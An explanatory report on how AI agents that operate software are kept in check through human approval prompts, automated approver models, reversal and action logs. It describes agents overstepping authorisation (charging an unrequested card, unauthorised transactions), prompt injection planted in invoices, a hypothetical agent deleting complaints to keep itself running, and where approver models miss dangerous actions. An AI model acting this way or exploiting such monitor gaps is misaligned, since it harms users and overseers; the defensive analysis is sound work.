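# Human approval, reversal and record-keeping for AI agents that operate computers and business software

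## What these agents do and how their mistakes take effect

An operator agent is an AI model that acts in software on a user's behalf. It follows written instructions to open web pages, fill in forms, edit customer records or send messages, either by working a computer's mouse and keyboard or by calling the underlying programs directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, sell this ability to developers, who build it into tools for programming, customer service and office administration. A reader can disregard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an operator agent may already have charged a card by the time someone notices its mistake.

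People who build and study these agents disagree about how to contain such mistakes. Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent issues an action, where the action takes effect, and whether anyone can reverse it.

### The action loop

Operator agents repeat a cycle of observing, choosing an action and executing it. *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's manual for developers, describes the steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's task and a list of tools, 17 in the current version, including screenshot, left click, type and scroll. The model replies with a request, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 pixels down the screenshot. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so the developer's program performs the click in an isolated environment and returns a result. A screenshot request returns an image, while a click may return only the word "OK". The cycle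 repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

That "OK" confirms that the click was sent but doesn't show what the application did next. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes a step worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate the outcome. OpenAI describes the same loop, in which developers could similarly misread the status "completed" on a requested action. It means that the model has finished writing the request, but the developer's program still has to carry it out.

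An agent can also make a mistake because the screen may change while the model is choosing a click from a screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent observed but is no longer valid on the screen where it lands. For example, a list of customers might re-sort itself, so that a click aimed at one row hits the row below. Waiting for a person to approve the click gives the screen more time to change. Sample code from OpenAI therefore checks the target's position again after approval, immediately before clicking.

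The model can also request several actions in one reply, such as clicking the amount field, typing a figure and pressing Enter. Anthropic tells developers to run such a batch in order, stop at the first failure, and put any human confirmation before each action, because one batch can complete a multistep operation. A person who confirmed only once, at the start, would approve the later actions before seeing what they act on.

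### Clicks and named functions

Agents use the screen because some software gives them no other way to operate it. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* presents the ability to work in applications that weren't built for automation as the main selling point. But the request "left click at this position" looks the same whether the button there previews an invoice or sends it. AI Engineer's *Computer Use*, an explainer based largely on conference talks, lists this among the field's open problems. A program that decides whether to allow the click must work out from the screen what it will do, and can misread the screen as the agent might. A button's name may also be too little to identify it. In the explainer's example, a table has two "Edit" buttons that differ only by row, one for Project Cedar and one for Project Maple.

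An agent can instead call a function. The developer gives each function a name, a description and a list of arguments, and the model fills in the arguments. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how agents recover from failures in business software, uses a function called process_renewal, with a subscription number and an amount of $1,200. A checking program can read that request directly and apply a rule to it, such as pausing every charge above $500.

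Agents that call functions or type text commands can also get clearer feedback than agents that operate a screen. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) compares screen agents with agents that type commands. Both run the same loop, but a command returns text and an exit code that marks success or failure, while a screenshot needs interpreting. However, the paper also describes typed commands as far more consequential and harder to reverse than clicks.

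A function's name doesn't show whether its effects can be undone. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker attach hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, translated these hints into classes of reversibility for 481 tools and compared the result with their own draft ratings. The two differed for 118 tools, including all 13 whose effects a further action could offset, a case the hints cannot express. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, the outcome matched the draft ratings for only 75. The 118 mismatches are therefore weak evidence of how often the hints are wrong, but the standard clearly lacks a category for effects that can be offset.

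In practice, the distinction between clicking and calling functions has become less clear. Anthropic now offers a browser tool that reads the structure of a web page alongside the screenshot. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short scripts that operate the interface. One script can contain many actions, and approving it as a whole would allow all of them at once, so OpenAI advises developers to check permissions inside the functions that the script calls.

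### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Suppose a manager asks an agent to renew a customer's subscription, and the agent picks the wrong customer. Before anyone notices, it changes the renewal date in that customer's record, charges them $1,200, and emails them a confirmation.

The change to the record is *reversible*: someone can restore the earlier state exactly. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put this formally. An action a is reversible if it has an inverse a⁻¹ such that

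exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id,

which means that performing the action and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. Waghmare and Sufi translate the idea into three working conditions. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full. Whoever reverses the change must already have the authority to write the old state back, without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. For the renewal date, this means that the system kept the old date, that the agent's account can edit the field, and that the customer has not yet looked at it.

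The charge is *compensable*, meaning that it can't be erased but a further action can offset it. A refund returns the $1,200, but it leaves two entries on the customer's statement, and the customer may have been short of money in between. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for running agents' actions as transactions, labels refundable purchases "reversible-with-cost". Waghmare and Sufi require not only that a refund be available, but also that the cost of compensating be bounded and knowable and that the user accept any effects that remain.

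The email is *irreversible*, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state or offset the effect. But Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts it as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders the same way, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The stricter reading is better for deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, because a general rule about sending email has to cover both harmless and harmful messages. A correction may be enough after a harmless confirmation, but it can't undo the disclosure if the email gave one customer another customer's address.

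The same kind of action can also belong to different classes in different circumstances. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for making screen agents recoverable, classifies an unsubmitted tick box as reversible and a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Sah and colleagues classify a cross-border wire transfer as compensable. Both can be right, depending on whether the receiving bank will return the money.

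An agent's edit is harder to reverse once other people have made later changes. Waghmare and Sufi restored files to copies saved before an agent began editing, after a second writer had changed a separate paragraph. This erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work in all four, but when both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. If a colleague in accounts corrects the customer's address at noon, restoring the whole record from a ten o'clock copy destroys the correction, even though the original edit was reversible when the agent made it.

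Zhai and colleagues define the reversibility ratio ρ(T) of a task T as the share of available tools that change nothing or have reversible effects. If the tools are one to look up the customer, one to edit the record, one to charge and one to send email, the ratio is 0.5, because only the first two qualify. They argue that once an agent has performed an action that conflicts with what the user wants, better planning cannot remove the burden of compensating for it. Only different tools, or an order of work that leaves the irreversible steps until last, can do that, in their view. The argument is sound but limited, because it follows almost directly from the definitions. The ratio only counts the available tools, so it ignores how often the agent uses each one and how much damage each can do, such as whether a charge is $1 or $12,000. Waghmare and Sufi also stress that severity needs a separate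 judgement.

### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which the company's engineers describe an approval system for their programming agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager initiative.** The agent understands the goal and goes further than the user would allow. The customer's card has expired, so the agent charges another card whose details it found in an old email.
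- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what its action will reach. It deletes a mailing list that it took for a test copy, and the sales team was using the list.
- **Planted instructions**, or prompt injection. Text in something the agent reads redirects it. A supplier's invoice contains a line telling the agent to change the bank account for future payments.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. It removes complaints about its work from the shared inbox so that the manager will keep it running.

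The engineers wrote in early 2026 that they did not see misalignment of this kind in practice, though they evaluate every model for it before release. They attributed the past incidents they describe, such as an attempted migration of a live database, to overeagerness. This is one company's experience with its own models, mostly in programming, but it suggests that approvers will have trouble spotting overeager actions, which contain nothing hostile and look like sensible problem-solving. An approver can recognise such an action by checking it against the *authorisation scope*, the set of actions and targets the user has actually permitted, but users seldom spell that out.

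Anthropic's remedy in all four cases is to block the action. The differences between the cases matter more once an action has gone through. An agent that made an honest mistake can usually help fix it, but an agent acting on planted instructions gives an unreliable account of what it did, so anyone repairing the damage needs a record that the agent did not write.

### Gates, records and the four views

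An *approval gate* is a point where an action waits until a person or a program allows it. It has to be somewhere the agent cannot remove it. AI Engineer gives the example of Zendesk, a customer-service program whose draft mode warns the user before a reply goes to a customer. An agent in control of the screen can turn draft mode off, which also removes the warning.

A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. It can fail, and even if it succeeds, it may not restore the original state. Database engineers have long used sagas, in which each step of a long task has a compensating action ready.

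An *action log* is a lasting record of what the agent tried, with which inputs, and what came back. For each call, Sah and colleagues log whether the remote system made the change and, in a separate field, whether the agent received confirmation. In a *lost acknowledgement*, the charge goes through but the confirmation never arrives. An agent that then tries again may charge the customer twice unless the request carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the payment system detect a repeat. A *receipt* links one completed action to its approval, its result and the identifier needed to reverse it. For the renewal, the receipt shows who approved the $1,200, whether the charge succeeded, and the payment processor's number for it.

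There are four competing views on how to use these parts. The first is that a person should approve actions before they happen. OpenAI tells developers to ask the user immediately before payments, deletions and outgoing messages, on the principle that a model's request to act is not permission. The second is that an *automated approver*, a separate model, should allow or block actions in the person's place. Anthropic made this standard for new sessions on several of its plans in August, with most Claude apps due to follow from late October (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The third is to let the agent act, then restore records and take compensating actions when it errs. The fourth is to hold effects back until the work has passed its checks. *Atomix* does this by queuing emails and transfers and releasing them only when the task commits.

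Some disagreements over how to control these agents concern facts that experiments can test. One is whether *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention as requests pile up, makes people miss the wrong customer's name on the fortieth prompt of the day. Another is whether an automated approver can tell that "renew this subscription" authorized the $1,200 charge but not the use of the second card. The case for reversal depends on whether an agent can find out what happened and repair it when the connection drops partway through a task. Delaying an action's effects assumes that checks can find mistakes before the effects are released and that the task can continue in the meantime. People also disagree about whether a person must make certain decisions even where a machine would make fewer mistakes, and measuring accuracy will not settle that question.

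## The case for asking a person before consequential actions

A manager who asks an agent to renew a customer's subscription knows which customer they mean. The agent has to infer it from a short instruction and whatever it finds on the screen, and being better at operating software doesn't give it a fact that the instruction left out. If the agent stops before charging the card and shows the customer's name and the amount, the manager can check both in a few seconds. Correcting a wrong charge takes a refund, an apology and perhaps an hour of somebody's time, but nobody can take back an email that discloses another customer's address.

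Approval also works regardless of what caused the mistake. The manager can reject a charge to the wrong card without knowing whether the agent misread a table, took too much initiative or followed instructions planted in an invoice. The agent doesn't need to stop often, because it can find the customer, read the contract and fill in the form unattended, then ask before submitting it.

Asking a person before a consequential action can prevent a mistake only if the agent stops at the right moment, the prompt shows the detail that is wrong, and the person reads it. The designs in this section mostly address the first two conditions. Other experiments have measured how often people then catch the mistake.

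### Operator and ChatGPT agent

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that operated a web browser using screenshots. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of the model, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks OpenAI expected from users, such as purchases and email management. OpenAI found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree, or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two mistaken bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order.

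With five cases in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the model is now almost two years old. The kind of mistake is more informative than the rate. In each of the five, the agent took an everyday action but got a detail wrong, and the user could have recognised the error if the agent had shown them the action first.

OpenAI trained Operator to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world. For example, when a user told it to delete every email under one label, it selected the emails and asked whether to proceed. In 607 test tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI credited confirmations with cutting the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That figure is hard to accept as stated, because the tasks tested only whether the model asked, and the reduction in harm also depends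 on whether the user notices a mistake, such as a wrong recipient.

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported a confirmation rate of 94% for a new version of Operator, which asked before every financial transaction in the test set. ChatGPT agent followed in July, combining the browser with a command line and access to connected apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the agent an overall rate of 91.0%, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% it lists for the two Operator models. OpenAI said flaws in the evaluation made 91.0% an underestimate. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions, 100% of changes to permissions, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

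That difference matters in a long task. Suppose a task contains ten consequential actions and the chance of asking is independent for each. An agent that asks 91% of the time would skip at least one prompt in about 61% of such tasks, compared with about 1% for an agent that asks 99.9% of the time. However, these scores count only missing prompts, not unnecessary ones, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

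Both products also had a *watch mode*, which did not rely on the model to recognise a risky action. On sites where mistakes could do more damage, such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, the same restriction applied for the rest of the task. A user who is watching can stop mistakes that the agent would not have asked about. But software can't tell whether a user who is present is paying attention, and a user who must stay at the screen saves little time by delegating.

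Letting users take control whenever they like has a similar weakness. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed and interviewed eight people using three agents, including ChatGPT agent. Six said that being able to take control still left them unsure when to check.

OpenAI had its agents decline the most dangerous tasks and leave them to the user. Operator refused banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks in 94% of synthetic tests. ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, in 89% of tests, down from 98% for the newer Operator model.

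### What current agents ask about

OpenAI's guide for developers, in a version that covers GPT-5.5, sorts actions into three levels:

- **The user takes over** for the final step of changing a password and for getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall.
- **The agent asks every time**, immediately beforehand, for actions such as deleting data, changing who has access to something, installing newly downloaded software, sending a message, or confirming a payment.
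- **Earlier permission is enough** for actions such as logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files, or sending sensitive data for a use the user specifically approved.

Only the user's own instructions count as permission. If a supplier's email tells the agent to change a bank account, the agent should treat that as a reason to stop, however urgent the wording.

For its newest models, OpenAI combines training with a written confirmation policy that the agent receives as instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces that include email, sales and project-management software. The table gives the overall rate of unintended outcomes and the rate of unauthorised transactions. The transaction rate can be higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculates it only over the tests that could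 lead to such a transaction.

| Model | All outcomes, no policy | All outcomes, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, so the rates overstate everyday failures. The policy cut unintended outcomes by more than half in the three older models but by only about an eighth in Astra, which made far fewer mistakes without it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of asking from that of general caution, so some of the improvement may come from caution. Even with the policy, Astra's rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%.

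In late September OpenAI launched dots, agents based on Astra that run continuously and take on work without waiting for a prompt. Dots have their own confirmation policy, which OpenAI changed after testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation. The changes worked in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told a dot never to ask.

Permission given at the start also becomes a less reliable guide as work accumulates. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of authorisation often changed without explanation from the user. Increasing the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten raised the share of runs with a flagged violation from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, but the result supports asking again just before the agent acts.

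Consumer and office products often have stricter approval rules for changing data than for reading it. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that make ChatGPT ask about everything, ask only about changes, or approve low-risk actions automatically. An older page of Microsoft 365 Copilot documentation describes showing users the data about to go to an outside plugin and asking them to allow it. Users can normally turn off later prompts for requests that retrieve data, but not for requests that create, change or delete it. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything. The user can approve one action or allow that function for the whole session.

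This line is easy to apply, but it treats a $1,200 charge the same as a change to a status field. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains of having to confirm every small edit that ChatGPT makes to planning records in the program Notion, though they approve it every time. One option they suggest is to require confirmation only for destructive actions. Programmers face the same burden with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, whose default mode requires frequent human approval, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI, like Anthropic, now offers a second model as approver.

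### Gates that the software enforces

An agent trained or instructed to ask for approval can still fail to ask. Developers can instead build the approval requirement into the program that executes the agent's actions.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses such gates at two points. Before any work starts, a coordinating model asks the user a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit the steps or ask for a new plan, and the agents start only after the user accepts. If the work later goes off course and needs a new plan, the user has to approve that as well. In one example, a user wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop and the agent plans to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it can correct the plan before the agent wastes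 time.

But a plan contains few details, so a good step such as "Renew the subscription" can still end with a charge to the wrong customer. Magentic-UI therefore also passes every action through an *action guard*. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. The software asks the user to approve or reject actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and immediately runs those that never are, such as scrolling. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a separate call to a language model determines whether to ask the user.

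Agents that work through the screen take many of their consequential actions by clicking. For a click, the software guarantees only that a model will consider whether to ask the user first.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, is stricter. AWS argues that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request should not decide how risky the request is, because an attacker could use that content to make the request look harmless. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check. This approach is practical for agents that call named functions, but much harder to apply to agents that click.

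### Teaching an agent to notice ambiguity

Fixed rules can stop every large charge, but they can't detect that an instruction fits two customers equally well. The agent itself has to notice that it lacks the information to choose between them.

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriOS*, trained an agent to ask a person when needed. They collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites. About 60% showed one of four situations in which the agent should ask: a fault such as an unexpected pop-up or a lost connection, a sensitive action such as releasing the user's location, an instruction with information missing, or several options that all fit the instruction. Annotators wrote what the agent should ask and how the person would answer.

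The researchers split each example into two training tasks. In the first, the model saw the instruction and the screen, and learned to name the situation and write the question. In the second, it also saw the question and the answer, and learned to choose the right action. A further round of trial-and-error training gave equal weight to asking correctly and acting correctly. In use, the agent acts alone when it judges the situation normal. Otherwise it asks one question and then has to act on the answer.

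The larger version chose the correct action on 73.8% of test screens, against 54.0% for the strongest existing model. The gain was greatest where the instruction lacked information, with 73% correct against a previous best of 21%. On normal screens it scored 70%, slightly below the strongest existing model's 72%. The existing models did not receive the person's answers, so part of the gap comes from the information those answers supplied, which is consistent with the case for asking.

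Recognising when to ask remained the weak point. The main trained versions identified the situation correctly in 75% to 80% of cases, compared with 47% to 61% for existing models. Some of those errors are harmless because the agent confuses two situations that both call for a question. Wu and colleagues tested single screens rather than whole tasks, and their models are small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the best agents perform now. But an agent that asks about ambiguity can complement fixed rules that stop payments and deletions.

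### Approval in business software

Companies often attach the gate to a particular function. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* describes an example in a web app for building office agents. Before an agent changes data in another program, a panel shows the program, the specific record if known, and a short description of the change, which the user can allow or cancel. For some actions, including updates to records in the sales program Salesforce, allowing the change opens a preview where the user can correct individual fields. The manager could fix a wrong renewal date there without making the agent start again.

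Some actions have no preview. When an agent creates an email or document through Google's or Microsoft's programs, clicking "Allow" runs the action immediately. This does little harm if the result is a draft, but if the agent sends the email, the user has approved text they may not have seen in final form.

If one run makes several changes, each gets its own approval prompt. An agent might create a status report, wait for approval, and then put the report's address in a comment that needs a second approval. The person who builds the agent can switch off the prompt for steps they trust.

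AWS describes a similar confirmation step in its Amazon Bedrock Agents service. Before running a function, the service sends the function's name and values to the application using the agent, which asks the user to approve or reject the call. In a variant called *return of control*, the application receives the whole call and can check it, change its values or reject it.

The approver may also be someone other than the user. In AWS's design, the workflow pauses and issues a token, a code that identifies the waiting step. An approval application shows the request to a reviewer and uses the token to resume or stop the workflow. If the reviewer doesn't respond within a time limit set by the company, the software typically blocks the action, though it can send the request to another reviewer instead. Riskier actions can require several reviewers.

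A separate reviewer brings knowledge that the user may lack, such as a spending limit or a customer's payment history. But one reason for asking the user is lost, because the reviewer doesn't know what the user meant. A finance manager can confirm that $1,200 is the correct renewal price and still approve it for the wrong customer. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the key facts highlighted. Reviewers should also see the user's original request.

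When an agent runs in the background, there may be nobody at the screen to approve its actions. Glean's product allows only a small set of changes in the background, and those run without a prompt. An optional inbox notifies users when a run is blocked and waiting for approval. Queues like this let people answer requests when they have time, but the longer wait makes it more important to check again before charging a customer, who may have renewed by phone in the meantime.

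AWS also warns that people rubber-stamp requests when they are asked to approve every action. It allows standing approvals for routine work if each one is revocable and limited to a specific command, set of values or resource. A standing approval for all future charges would remove the person from the decision.

### When to ask

OpenAI advises developers to have the agent make as much safe progress as it can before asking for approval. The agent should stop immediately before the risky action and explain what it will do and what the risk is. By then the user can see details such as the actual customer and amount instead of a general intention. But the agent should ask before typing sensitive data into a form, because a website may receive the data before anyone presses "Submit". Developers can group several well-defined actions that are about to happen into one approval request, but shouldn't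 include later steps that are still unclear.

Asking the user late in a task protects against harm, but it can waste time. If the agent opens the wrong customer's file at step two of twelve, the user finds out only after it has done ten more steps on that file. Zhou and colleagues studied where to add checks during a task. In their interviews, seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. After an error, people typically inspected the steps from the beginning, found the first wrong one, explained the correction, and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

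The researchers turned this pattern into a model of expected time. Let i be the last step the user has verified and j the next step at which the agent will ask. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P · T\*(j) + Σ Q(m) · [D + R + T\*(m − 1)].

C is the time one check takes. P is the probability that every step after i, up to and including j, is correct, which is the product of the steps' individual probabilities. Q(m) is the probability that the first error occurs at step m, and the sum runs over the same steps. D is the time to find and explain the error, R is the time to redo the work, and T\* is the shortest expected time to finish from the step in brackets. Frequent checks increase total checking time, while long gaps between checks increase D and R. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the shortest expected time.

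Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent for online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did one version of each task with intermediate checks and another with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average task time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

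The 13.54% probably overstates what users would save in practice. Every task in the timed comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have none. A more accurate agent would need fewer checks. The study also didn't compare the schedule with OpenAI's recommendation of a single prompt before the last risky step.

More importantly, the model minimises time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step. Redoing a step can fix a bad search or image crop, but not an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. An agent can use their schedule to avoid wasted work and still ask a person before every payment or message.

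### The cost of a question

A simple calculation shows when a prompt is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if it goes through, d the probability that the person catches the error when asked, and c the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is (1 − d) × p × L + c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

d × p × L > c.

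Suppose that in the $1,200 renewal example, the agent picks the wrong customer 2% of the time, the manager catches 70% of wrong charges, an uncaught error costs the full $1,200, and each prompt costs $2 in time and interruption. These figures are invented for illustration. The prompt then prevents an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.02 × $1,200 = $16.80, more than eight times its cost. Changing any one of these assumptions can make the prompt cost more than it saves.

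| Assumption | Expected loss prevented | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $16.80 | Yes |
| A refund limits the loss to $100 | $1.40 | No |
| The agent errs 0.2% of the time | $1.68 | No |
| The manager catches 5% of errors | $1.20 | No |

Supporters of the other approaches challenge these same points. Those who favour reversal argue that refunds and restored records keep L small. The results for Astra suggest that better models reduce p. If people approve requests without reading them, d falls towards zero and the prompt only adds delay.

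The formula also gives a threshold for a fixed rule. With the original figures and a loss equal to the charge, the company should ask about any charge above roughly $143. For an email containing a customer's personal details, L may be so large that asking is worthwhile even at a very low error rate, provided the person reads the prompt. The cost c is harder to estimate than a few seconds of salary because it should also include the harm when a person wrongly rejects a correct action and any attention each prompt takes away from the next.

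## The case for letting a second model approve actions

In the renewal example, the $2 cost of each prompt represents the manager's time and attention, which both run short when an agent sends many prompts. A second model needs only a little computation to review an action. It can check the four-hundredth action of the day as carefully as the first, and involve the manager only when it can't decide. The manager then sees a few prompts that need thought instead of hundreds that should nearly all be approved.

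An agent that checks its own actions is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, because its training rewards it for completing tasks. Trębacz and colleagues therefore use a separate reviewer whose only job is to decide whether an action should run. A separate reviewer is also easier to test. Developers can run it on a fixed set of dangerous actions, count how many it approves, change its instructions and run it again.

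Supporters also argue that users find ways to avoid prompts that annoy them. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, started with permission checks switched off. As of June, almost half of the active users of its command-line version had written standing permissions for typed commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow practically anything. Without an automated approver, these users' agents would often act with no approval at all. The argument is weaker for a manager whose agent asks only about payments, because someone who gets a few prompts a day has little reason to switch them off.

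### How Claude's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules settle most actions before a model checks them. As Anthropic explains, reading and searching files can't change anything, so those actions run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because programmers can review them and restore earlier versions. Users and companies can add rules that forbid a command or always require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a permission would let the most damaging commands skip the model's check.

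The remaining actions, which include most typed commands, requests to websites, changes made through connected programs, and edits outside the project folder, go to the approver. A fast filter first gives a one-word answer, either yes to block the action or no to allow it, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model reviews the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the system uses the slower reasoning only on the few that don't.

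The approver's instructions direct it to judge what an action would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the approver examines the script. The current version applies its rules in a set order, which Anthropic documents for administrators:

1. Absolute prohibitions block an action even if the user asked for it.
2. Ordinary block rules cover destructive or risky actions.
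3. Listed exceptions can lift an ordinary block.
4. A user's explicit request can lift it too, if it describes the exact action.

A general request doesn't count as explicit authorisation. Asking Claude to force-push a named branch authorises it to overwrite that branch's history in the shared copy of the code, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. Similarly, asking it to "sort out the Cedar account" would not authorise a $1,200 charge.

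### What the approver can and cannot see

The approver sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent could write a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already approved a deletion. It also removes tool results, the content returned by files, web pages and other programs, because an attacker would plant instructions there. If a supplier's invoice contains an instruction to send customer data to an outside address and the agent follows it, the approver sees an attempt to send out data that the user never mentioned, but not the invoice.

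In Anthropic's tests of other arrangements, the approver caught fewer overeager actions when it also saw the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

In the renewal example, the restricted view can keep the approver from catching a mistake. The manager writes "renew Cedar's subscription", and the agent calls the renewal function with subscription number 4417, which belongs to Maple. The customer record that would reveal the mistake is a tool result, so the approver can't check it. The approver could still block the charge because the manager never named 4417. Anthropic gives a similar case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the closest name. But an approver that blocked every action using an identifier the agent had looked up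 would stop a lot of correct work. An approver with this view is therefore better at catching a kind of action the user didn't request than a requested action on the wrong record.

A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction. Since March, Anthropic has also given the approver selected facts, such as which unsaved code changes a command could discard.

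### What happens after a block

When the approver blocks an action, the agent receives the reason as the action's result, along with an instruction to find a safer route without working around the restriction. If the approver stops an upload to a public website, for example, the agent might save the file to the company's own drive. Claude Code passes control to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running without an interface for asking a person, it ends the session instead.

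The user can also overrule a block by naming the exact action in a message or selecting it from a list of recent blocks. The approver then checks the new attempt and may still block it.

### What the second look gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the filter followed by the second look. The tests used 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had exceeded what an employee wanted. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second look cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised misses from 1.8% to 5.7%.

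The increase occurs because the second look is designed to review only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but can't catch one the filter allowed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 20 (an assumed 0.2%) are dangerous. The calculation applies Anthropic's rates for ordinary and overeager actions to all 10,000.

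| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Share of blocks that stop a dangerous action | 2% | 29% |

The second look avoids about 808 false blocks but lets through about two more dangerous actions, which is roughly 390 false blocks avoided for each extra miss. If each false block costs $2, as a prompt did in the earlier example, the second look saves money as long as the average missed action does less than about $780 of damage. If only two in 10,000 actions are dangerous, that threshold rises to about $7,800. For actions with irreversible effects, such as disclosing customer data, the fast filter alone could be the better choice.

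A company could also send everything the filter flags to a person. In this example, that person would receive about 867 requests, 98% of them harmless, which would bring back the fatigue the approver was meant to relieve. With both stages, a mistaken block usually means one retry by the agent. If mistaken blocks were spread evenly, they would reach the session limit of twenty only after about 5,000 harmless actions. In practice they cluster, because an approver that hasn't been told a company's internal website is safe will block it every time.

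The 17% is uncertain because it corresponds to only nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) The sample also contains only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, and arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

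### From preview to default

Auto mode went from a preview to the standard setting in under five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it to Team plan customers on 24 March, and it became generally available in Claude Code on 10 July. At launch, Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments.

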